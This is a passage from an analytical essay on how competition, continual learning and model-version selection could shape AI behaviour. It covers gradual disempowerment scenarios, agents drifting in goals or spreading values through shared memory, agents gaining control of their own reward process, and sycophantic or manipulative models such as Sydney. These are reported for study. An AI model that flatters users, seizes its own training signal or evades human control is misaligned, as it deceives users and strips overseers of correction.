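Competition is a different kind of selection, which can operate without any model seeking anything. Critch argues that the ruin of humanity in his stories can be described in two compatible ways, as the result of many firms and systems each contributing or of competitive pressure gradually excluding people from control. The second description leads to different remedies, because if another firm or system will take over whatever step a reformer blocks, aligning or shutting down one AI system won't stop the process. Changing the terms of competition might even be easier. Similarly,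 in his restaurant example, it can be simpler to keep one walker away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere.

In another of Critch's stories, the Flash War, two countries build AI systems that watch each other's arsenals, and each threatens all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. Retaliation is automatic in one version of the story, and in the other, officials follow public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. Everyone dies in both. No system has to learn anything for this to happen, so the story supports Critch's claim that the structure of a situation can matter more than who acts in it. But the story doesn't involve selection either, so the argument about selection has to rest on his stories about firms.

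In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that AIs are subject to selection. One objection is that a new pretraining run discards everything the old copies gained. Hendrycks answers that the training recipe is still inherited, because developers who train from scratch reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked, and rivals imitate products that sell. He gives web browsers as an example. Chrome attracted users with features that others copied, while Internet Explorer declined until Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

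Hendrycks then says that being useful would help an AI system spread, and so would merely appearing useful. He imagines one system that is easy to switch off and another so built into daily operations that removing it would be painful. People will switch off the first much more readily, so the second kind will persist. This could happen even if the system's weights were frozen. The system also needn't intend it, since Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, intended or not.

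His account makes the inheritance condition very easy to meet, because any influence of one generation on the next counts. That is enough to show that selection can operate, but not how strong it is. For example, a developer that keeps last year's architecture but changes its reward functions meets the condition, even though the trait that matters may not carry over.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason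 to educate citizens and extend political rights. Cultures that badly harmed their members tended to disappear with them.

If AI replaces human labour and judgement, the systems no longer need people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep representing its citizens. Companies without strict human oversight outcompete those that keep it, and can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

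Competition among companies selects for something new by favouring those that remove people. In states and cultures, the change is mostly the loss of an old selection pressure that used to eliminate institutions when they failed the people they depended on. Neither mechanism requires a model to learn after release.

One of their examples does connect events in the world to later models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and occasionally manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, fall into similar behaviour after only a few lines of prompting. A trait that attracted attention in one deployed model may thus have passed to others through public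 text, without any online update. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a capable model can imitate many characters on request. Commercial vendors now usually modify their models to prevent the behaviour.

### What competition changes when the weights stay fixed

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. In its usual form it is

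change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how much each member grows or multiplies, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection. It is positive when members with more of the trait grow faster than the others. The second term covers changes to the trait itself as it passes on, for example when a vendor retrains its model. If we take the trait to be something fixed in a model's weights, the second term is zero until the next release. The first need not be.

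Selection among objectives still requires firms whose AI systems pursue different objectives. Critch's story includes little of this variation, but Hendrycks describes it. He expects users to set their own AI agents' goals and limits, so that one firm tells its agent not to break the law while a less responsible firm tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. If firms with the looser rule start with half the market and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the rest, they will have about 62 per cent of it after ten years, even if no AI system's weights change.

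In this example, every firm could be using the same model, because the firms differ in the instructions they give it. Competition has made a bad instruction more common but has not changed how the model would behave under other instructions. This is an easier problem than a hidden goal in the weights, because people can read instructions and a court can punish a firm for writing them. It is also a familiar problem, since firms already gain by breaking laws when the fines are small. Market selection would change the weights only if developers trained later models to suit the firms that had grown.

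Even so, people could lose control without any change in a model's goals. For example, a company's automated chief executive might meet with the board before every major decision. If a rival dropped such meetings and started closing deals faster, the board would drop them too. The chief executive would still run on the same weights and follow the board's instructions, but the directors would know much less about what their company does. All the boards might prefer to keep the meetings, but any board that was the only one to keep them would fall behind.

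The natural objection is that a company run by a system that serves its shareholders would still pay them, or spend its resources as they wished. Competition would not obviously prevent this, because a firm loses little growth by setting aside a small amount for its owners' welfare. A system that served its owners well would also warn them if they were heading for disaster. The objection is strong against the ending of Critch's story, in which companies use up the drinking water while their owners die. It is weaker against the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich through shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does.

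### Whether people would push back

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether handing decisions to AI has to mean losing control. It suggests that aligned AI could increase people's effective control, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, possibly with the help of powerful AI, whereas a sudden takeover may leave no time. This is a good reason to work on sudden takeovers first, but a weaker reason for confidence about gradual loss of control, because Kulveit and colleagues predict that people's means of responding will shrink during the same years in which the problem becomes clear.

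Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. They therefore show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, perhaps long before AI can displace them. Jedlička takes the history of military technology to suggest that an invention creates an option and people then decide whether to use it.

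The charge is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, voting and regulation, and argue that these checks will weaken as human labour loses its value. But Jedlička is probably right about timing. Workers have the most leverage while firms still need them, which is also when the first large job losses would give them a reason to use it. Critch would presumably reply that resistance in one country sends business to another, as in his story about countries with looser rules. That depends on how easily production can move and whether governments can agree on common limits, neither of which has much to do with how a model learns.

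## Two views of what continual learning would change

People disagree on whether a model that kept learning while in use would be more dangerous than a frozen one or easier to correct. One view is that continual learning would let a system's results shape its later behaviour, which freezing the weights prevents. The other is that frequent updates would let people fix mistakes before they did much harm.

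Subramani, Arike and colleagues make the fullest case for the first view in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of six LessWrong posts. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (13 June 2026), describes three ways an agent's goals could change during use.

### Deployment as a training phase

Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks, remove those that reward bad conduct and mix in training that keeps the model's character steady. A strong continual learner might do most of its learning after release, on whatever work customers give it. Subramani and colleagues compare this to an extra phase of training whose objective is success at the job. They expect the learner to become more like an agent that scores well on that objective.

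If the investment adviser in Christiano's 2021 story learned continually from its clients' balances, it would do more of whatever raised them, without anyone at the developer first checking what it had learned.

Most of the post's examples come from human work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The closest AI example is an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Subramani and colleagues also worry about emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Jobs that last for weeks might add to the pressure by favouring agents that plan towards distant results.

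There is some direct evidence that harmless work can teach an agent the wrong thing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents with frozen weights a text memory. After each task, the agent stored a short lesson, and before a new task it read the three most relevant ones. In one experiment, the agents built up their memories on ordinary web tasks and then received harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of these without the memory and 50 per cent with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 23 per cent. All seven models tested got worse, on both web and household tasks.

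Longer prompts do not seem to explain the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38 per cent. They attribute the result to the lessons showing the agents how to finish tasks but never when to decline one. Agents that kept adding lessons during use got worse early on, and none returned to its starting level. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

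This experiment didn't reward harm, and the agents' goals may not have changed. It supports the claim that developers lose control over what agents learn during deployment, but it doesn't show that succeeding at a job leads agents to seek influence.

### Reflection and spread between agents

The second route is value systematization, a term from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as someone with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian who cares mainly about total welfare. This could lead to more concern for animals, or to the conclusion that killing everyone is good because it ends all suffering.

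Subramani and colleagues give several reasons why an agent might start to reflect on its goals:

- Its goals may conflict. An agent that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and may rank them.
- Its developer may want it to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude hopes that the model will endorse its core values after careful thought.
- It may face a situation where human preferences are unclear, so that following instructions requires working out what people would want.
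- It may change its view of what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare but not about other people's.

A chatbot without memory loses any such conclusion when the conversation ends, whereas a continual learner can keep it.

The fifth post, *Perspectives on continual learning*, reports a small survey of safety researchers. Eight of the nine who answered the question expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first of these agents that could do most human jobs. One respondent thought an agent with a single settled goal would have less reason to reconsider it. The survey is far too small to be conclusive, but the gap between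 the two answers seems reasonable, since an agent could examine its values and keep them.

Reflection adds variation, the first of Lewontin's conditions, since agents that began as identical copies could end up with different values. It is not a form of selection, because an agent could reason its way to a value that earns nobody any money.

Inheritance comes from the third route, in which values spread between agents. At present, one running copy of a model influences others mostly through people. For example, some chatbot characters, called "spiral personas", have persuaded users to post prompts that produce the same character in other chats. Agents that shared a memory bank or weight updates would not need people to pass anything along. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the behavioral selection model, argues that long-term influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread this way, because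 an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. An agent that prefers tidy code has much less reason to spread that preference.

The routes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit while working, turn it into a general goal when it reflects, and then pass it on through shared memory.

This weakens one of the best arguments for frozen weights, that one copy's success cannot change which traits are common among the rest. Once copies have different memories, the memories that agents pass on most often become more common. Shared text files could be enough to produce this effect. Subramani and colleagues cite an essay about agents that copy the files defining their personality and use them to start new agents. Such files would supply the heritable variation that exact copies of a frozen model lack.

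It is unclear how strong this selection would be, and Subramani and colleagues do not measure it. One survey respondent also pointed out that values can already spread between current agents, in which case continual learning would strengthen an existing process.

### Readable and unreadable updates

Subramani and colleagues think all these risks are much more severe if updates are unbounded and inscrutable. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the developer tested, and inscrutable if people can't tell what the agent has learned. Both are matters of degree, and some changes to weights may turn out to be interpretable.

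Suppose an agent keeps its lessons in a text file and records the conclusion that its supervisor is an obstacle. Someone can read the note, notice the same note in other agents' files and delete it, and the model itself is still the one the developer tested. If the agent had stored the conclusion by changing its weights, nobody could simply look it up, and removing it might mean discarding months of useful learning.

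The fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, therefore recommends agents that store memories in natural language, reason in text when using those memories, and let people edit them freely. It also suggests that an early lead for text could last, because developers would build tools that depend on text.

Text may not be enough for the hardest work, such as inventing whole new fields. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this would require changes to the weights, if language models can do it at all. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates, but might use them internally. If open-source developers released much more capable agents of this kind, companies would be under pressure to follow.

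The experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that reading an agent's stored lessons isn't always enough to catch harm. Each lesson was harmless, so a reviewer would probably have approved every line. The harm appeared only when an agent applied the lessons to a dangerous request. Deleting the memory would still have removed the problem, since the weights had not changed. The main advantage of storing lessons as text may therefore be that people can delete them, even when they can't predict their effects.

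### Methods that assume a fixed model

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche (2026) raises a similar worry about existing safety methods. Knoche compares today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Much safety work relies on a model's weights staying fixed during use. If they changed, the model's safety could drift in ways that are hard to monitor or predict.

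In Knoche's most interesting example, a model's behaviour can change while its goals stay the same. Safety training attaches behaviour to the model's current concepts, and further learning could change those concepts. A model that reliably refuses to help with deception might learn to classify a certain sales script as ordinary marketing. It would then write the script without having unlearned the rule against deception.

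Learning could also damage the rule itself. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that what a model learned in safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows, and that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things.

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan gave a keynote on the same problem in 2025 and repeated it with updated slides in February 2026. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) argues that the main methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a static model, take place before deployment and cost too much to repeat constantly. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute. Repeating the tests could create another problem, because a model that keeps learning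 may adapt to them.

Ordinary fine-tuning can already undo some of a model's earlier training. Chan cites a finding that training on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. In another case, a researcher trained OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a model that had only been pretrained.

Knoche's and Chan's arguments are mostly about losing protection rather than gaining selection pressure. Accidental overwriting doesn't particularly favour influence-seeking, but it matters indirectly for selection because a continual learner could acquire selfish or deceitful traits after the developer had finished looking for them. Subramani and colleagues call this the loss of a "last-mover advantage", since safety work would no longer be the last thing to shape the model.

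Chan suggests methods that might still work under continual learning, but doubts that they would be enough. Classifiers that need little compute could monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. Developers could also test whether an answer stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws in 2030 differ from those in 2025.

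Chan also states in the slides that alignment training based on reinforcement learning "cannot be done repeatedly". This seems too strong if a small amount of training would be enough. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a developer might give a model a little character training every day before redeploying it.

### The case for constant retraining

Daily correction is close to what the second view recommends. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) considers situations where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

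Under these conditions, a developer doesn't have to anticipate every difficult case before release. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but the new cases go into its training data and it adapts. Each mistake is small, so the total harm done while it adapts is small too. The developer mainly needs a good objective to train on.

Christiano states the aim formally. Let T be the number of decisions the AI makes, ρ (rho) the most that any single decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision. The aim is for the AI's total result to fall short of a fully aligned system's by no more than

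O(ρ k √T),

where O means "up to a constant factor". Suppose the constant is 1, a decision can cost at most $100 and the delay is 10 decisions. After 10,000 decisions, the bound is $100,000, or $10 per decision. After a million decisions, it is $1 per decision, because √T grows more slowly than T.

The bound depends heavily on the delay. If the system learns only after 1,000 decisions, the bound after a million decisions is $100 each, which guarantees nothing because no decision could cost more than that anyway. A slow developer might do far better than the bound, but this argument wouldn't guarantee it. This is the clearest way in which the second view favours continuous updating over occasional releases.

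The proof sketch works by splitting the total loss into steps. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of choosing output y at step t if the AI were aligned at every later step. If y[t] is the AI's actual choice and y*[t] is the aligned one, then

total loss = sum over all t of (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])).

Training that reduces the loss at each step therefore reduces the total. For convex problems, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, gradient descent provably achieves a bound of this kind. Neural networks are not convex, so Christiano argues more informally. If the best model is hard to find by training, this should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and any satisfactory alignment method must already make the aligned model about as easy to find as the unaligned one.

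Christiano presents this as a useful part of the alignment problem to solve first, but doesn't expect real deployments to meet its conditions. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said that deployed systems will almost certainly be able to fail too quickly for a guarantee about average behaviour to be enough. A system might work well but start killing people in one of every quadrillion decisions, and retraining it afterwards would not help.

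In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute try to design a deployment that does meet them. They imagine an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and earn rewards according to a human judge's verdict. If the rules make honesty the best strategy, training should bring the rate of dishonest answers below some limit, and further training during deployment should keep it there.

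Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. It would need reliable human judgements, a form of debate in which a debater can't win with a false argument that is practically impossible to refute, and evidence that the model isn't avoiding well-rewarded strategies to stop training from reinforcing them. Even then, they exclude value-laden questions and limit the agent's contact with the outside world. An adviser that invests clients' money could hardly work under these restrictions.

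The 2026 sequence also lists benefits of continual learning. A developer could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in a new situation, which might work better than the usual fix of adding a line to its instructions. Memories in plain language would give monitors more to examine, and an agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest. A commenter on the third post added that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values more reliably than what it writes. But Subramani and colleagues are unsure whether a method that teaches new skills well would teach good conduct equally well.

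### Where the two views part

For some jobs, the second view is probably right. If an agent sorts a company's internal documents and a clerk corrects every misfiled page the same afternoon, daily retraining should improve the agent and do little harm. The agent's objective roughly matches what the company wants, its mistakes are visible, and the clerk can undo them. Proponents of the first view doubt that these three conditions would hold across the work people are likely to delegate to AI.

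The objective is the most important of the three. Christiano's proof sketch uses the true value of each decision, but a developer usually has only a proxy, such as sales or a client's monthly balance. By the same reasoning, constant retraining would bring the agent close to the best possible performance on the proxy. If the best way to raise sales is to mislead customers, an agent that learns every night is worse than a frozen one that is bad at selling. Subramani and colleagues expect some real jobs to reward misconduct this way.

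Christiano recognizes this in *Low-stakes alignment*, where he imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still go badly wrong, "in a thousand tiny pieces", if people couldn't understand what the AI was doing. This closely resembles Part I of his 2019 story, so low stakes alone don't rule out gradual failure. One later commenter on the post thinks existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem. That may be true of work that people can easily check, but the gradual failure stories are about work that they can't.

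Errors also have to become visible in time for fast retraining to help. If a fraud takes six months to surface, an adviser that retrains every night on account balances is reinforced about 180 times before the first correction. Christiano accepts that the true effects of a decision may not be known for years, and lowers the goal to matching an aligned model in expectation. Someone still has to estimate those effects well enough to train on them.

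Changes that come from reflection could be even harder to catch. An agent might adopt a new long-term goal but keep doing its job perfectly, so its work would contain no errors for retraining to correct. In that case, readable memories would help more than faster updates.

Christiano's argument about repair assumes that the agent cannot quickly take over the process that corrects it. In the comments under the third post, one of its authors agreed that continual learning makes an agent more likely to gain control of its own reward mechanism. A developer can retrain one agent that has learned to do this, but fixing the problem is harder if the agent has already shared the method with thousands of others.

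The damage may also lie outside the AI systems. Christiano told Filan that once machines do nearly all the important work, people may have no comparable alternative to them, and the machines could eventually stop anyone who tried to take the work back. A society could reach that point through decisions that each seemed easy to reverse.

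## How developers, users and markets choose among model versions

Choosing among whole model versions is a form of selection that needs no gradient descent. The developer keeps one candidate and drops the others, and customers then choose among the models on sale. If these choices favour flattery or a more harmful trait, that trait could spread even though no model learns from its customers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a leading developer chooses among model versions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published it that May after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model too eager to please.

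### From many candidates to one release

The table follows a model from training to retirement. The stages up to release are OpenAI's.

| Stage | What varies | Who chooses | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training variants | Data, reward signals and other adjustments | Researchers | Whether each change helps when tested separately |
| Offline evaluations | Candidate models | Staff who read the scores | Results on fixed sets of mathematics, coding and chat tasks |
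| Expert spot checks | Candidate models | Experienced model designers | Judgement and taste |
| Safety evaluations | Candidate models | Safety reviewers | A minimum standard |
| Small A/B test | The candidate and the model in use | The company, using data from a few users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage |
| Release | Release the candidate or hold it back | The company | All the earlier results together |
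| Adoption | Products on the market | Users and firms | Quality, price, habit |
| Retirement | Versions still on sale | The company | Remaining use, among other things |

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. They also chose the reward signals and how to weight them. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Most of the variation at this stage is therefore between individual training choices rather than finished models. A change can pass its own test and still do harm when combined with others, which OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025.

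In its offline evaluations, OpenAI asks every candidate the same questions and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. In the less formal spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", people who know the company's rules well talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but in May 2025 they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do directly with the model's help. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's expectation that developers will eliminate deceitful models, at least for that period. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

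The A/B test is the only stage before full release that measures how ordinary users respond. Most of them probably don't know they are part of a test, and the company decides how much their responses count in choosing the winner. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they get done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that return rates had become the key measures of success, and that one candidate for the April 2025 update won its A/B tests because users came back more often. People return to tools that flatter them as well as tools that solve their problems, so a developer can't tell from the return rate which kind it has made.

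At release, OpenAI has to weigh measures that may disagree. In April 2025 it launched the update because trial users liked it, although some expert testers had said the behaviour felt slightly off. User approval therefore outweighed expert judgement in at least one decision to keep or drop a whole model. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback.

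### Picking the best of many on Chatbot Arena

OpenAI does not say how many finished candidate models it considers for each release. The best public count comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that a reward model uses for pairs of answers. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

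In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let a few developers test several unreleased models privately, publish the best score and withhold the others. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

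Testing many variants raises the best score for two reasons. Some variants really are better, and some are lucky in the prompts and voters they meet. If β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant k, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

for two or more variants drawn from the same distribution, as long as their scores vary at all. E stands for the expected value, so the best of several scores is on average higher than a single score. Singh and colleagues simulated how large the gain would be, but their figures are hard to reconcile. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. On Arena's scale, these gains would mean winning about 64 or 57 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal model.

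The researchers also tested this on the real site. Several of them work at Cohere, which sells language models and competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different checkpoints of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. With a 38-point gap, the higher-scoring checkpoint would win about 55 per cent of votes against the other. The margins of error are roughly 20 to 30 points either way and overlap in both tests, so even the larger gap could be partly luck.

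If a developer tests two identical copies of a model and publishes the one that scored higher by chance, the leaderboard changes but users get the same model. Only a choice between different models can select for a trait. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants but could not see their scores, so they don't show how Meta chose among them or what its choice favoured. Arena also did not guarantee that customers could use the version on its leaderboard. The 27 variants are good evidence that a large developer can produce many candidates at once, but much weaker evidence that voters' tastes decided which model hundreds of millions of people received.

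Arena also gives developers training data, which can make a model better at what Arena's users ask for without making it more knowledgeable. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere model on three mixtures, in which 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the examples came from Arena. As that share increased, the model's win rate against a Llama model on hard prompts from Arena, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve, at 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively.

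A variant that loses on Arena can still affect later models, because its developer keeps the prompts it received. Cohere increased the share of prompts it collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by running three variants instead of one.

### Market share as a selector

Customers try new models quickly. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. New models reached a fairly stable level of use within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, but use of rival companies' models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became heavily used without an obvious drop in the use of any model Fradkin compared it with. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, leaving out people who use ChatGPT directly,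 and an unusually large share of its use is for programming and role-play.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace, found that most people who try a model soon stop using it. But about 40 per cent of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. *State of AI* suggests that these users had work no earlier model could do, and built their systems around the first model that could. If so, a model's success depends partly on when it is released, and an equally good model released three months later might win far fewer lasting users.

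Firms also tend to add suppliers rather than replace them. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January 2026, puts monthly cancellations at about 4 per cent of business customers for both OpenAI and Anthropic. That would amount to about 39 per cent a year if every customer were equally likely to cancel. Cancellations favoured neither company. Anthropic grew because OpenAI's customers bought its service as well, and 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

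Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports Ramp's figures for April, when 34.4 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. By August the shares were 43.8 and 39.8 per cent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Both companies had gained customers since April, but Anthropic grew faster, and a difference in growth is enough for selection, as with Lewontin's bacteria.

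Surveys of larger firms also show little switching. heise's *Changing of the guard* describes a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which 11 per cent of firms had changed provider in the previous year. About two thirds had moved to newer models, and 23 per cent had kept the same model. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that many of OpenAI's business customers still used older models because they "work well enough". Both investors have an interest in which provider appears to be ahead, but less reason to distort how often customers switch.

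Consumers seem more willing to use several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 170 active users, 82.4 per cent of whom had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Participants were recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks, so the figure is probably too high for the general public. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, June 2026) reports that more people were choosing Gemini, although ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users.

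It is harder to say what the market selects for. Awan and colleagues found that people chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, DeepSeek because someone recommended it and Grok for its content policy. Interfaces and recommendations aren't part of a model's weights. In firms, the person who chooses a model may never use it. Ramp reports that some companies set a cheaper model as the default for all their staff, and its August figures show both OpenAI and Anthropic cutting prices. Market share therefore measures the success of a company's whole offer, and a flattering model could take share from an honest one because it has a better interface or a lower price.

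Losing market share affects later models only if the developer changes how it trains them in response. A clear recent case is OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo to prioritise improvements to ChatGPT over other projects, including AI agents and advertising. Search Engine Journal links the memo to competition from Google's Gemini 3 and says Altman wanted improvements in areas including personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could answer.

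Competition can change a large developer's priorities within weeks, but it is less clear whether it also changed the training recipe. Better servers can make a chatbot faster and more reliable without any change to its weights. Personalisation and a wider range of answers could involve new training, and both might make a model more agreeable, but the reports don't describe what the engineers did. A developer that wants to copy a rival's success also has to guess which part of the rival's product caused it.

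### Retirement moves customers to the successor

Customers have even less say when a version disappears. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the public code site GitHub for changes that developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google withdrew a model. Kim matched 5,139 changes to official announcements and had two people check a sample of 300. An estimated 82 per cent of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. The checkers found many planned changes among these, so not all of the programs had visibly broken.

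Only 8 per cent of the changes that named a new model switched to another provider. Between 68 and 74 per cent stayed with the provider that retired the old model, usually moving to its recommended successor, and 16 per cent added a second provider. Programs that broke were no more likely to switch than the others. Kim's data can't show what happened to abandoned programs or private code, so the true rate of leaving may be higher.

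These customers moved to the new version because the old one was no longer available, and many of them may never have compared the two. A developer could release a somewhat worse successor and still keep most of its business customers. A new version's success is therefore weak evidence that users prefer its behaviour, especially if the developer has removed the alternative.

The developer also decides which versions to retire. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. The company retired the model despite protests from attached users, who had saved it once before. Unlike an animal that has died, a retired model can still influence later generations. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, as Kim notes, and any developer can keep training on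 text an old model wrote.

### What passes from one version to the next

OpenAI says it updates its models by fine-tuning a pretrained base model on good answers "written by humans or existing models" and then training it with reinforcement learning. Each update starts with the weights of its base model. It can also pick up habits that an older model learned in later training if that model wrote some of the example answers, even when the update doesn't start from the older model's final weights. Developers also reuse reward signals, which can teach the same habit again.

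OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit across model versions. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. Staff looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The rise did not seem alarming, but both words became much more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

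Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of its responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response in that setting as outside it. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. The signal was meant to reward playful language, but it unintentionally rewarded mentions of goblins too.

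OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then found many examples containing these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which reward makes a tic more common, the model repeats the tic in new answers, and developers use some of those answers for further training.

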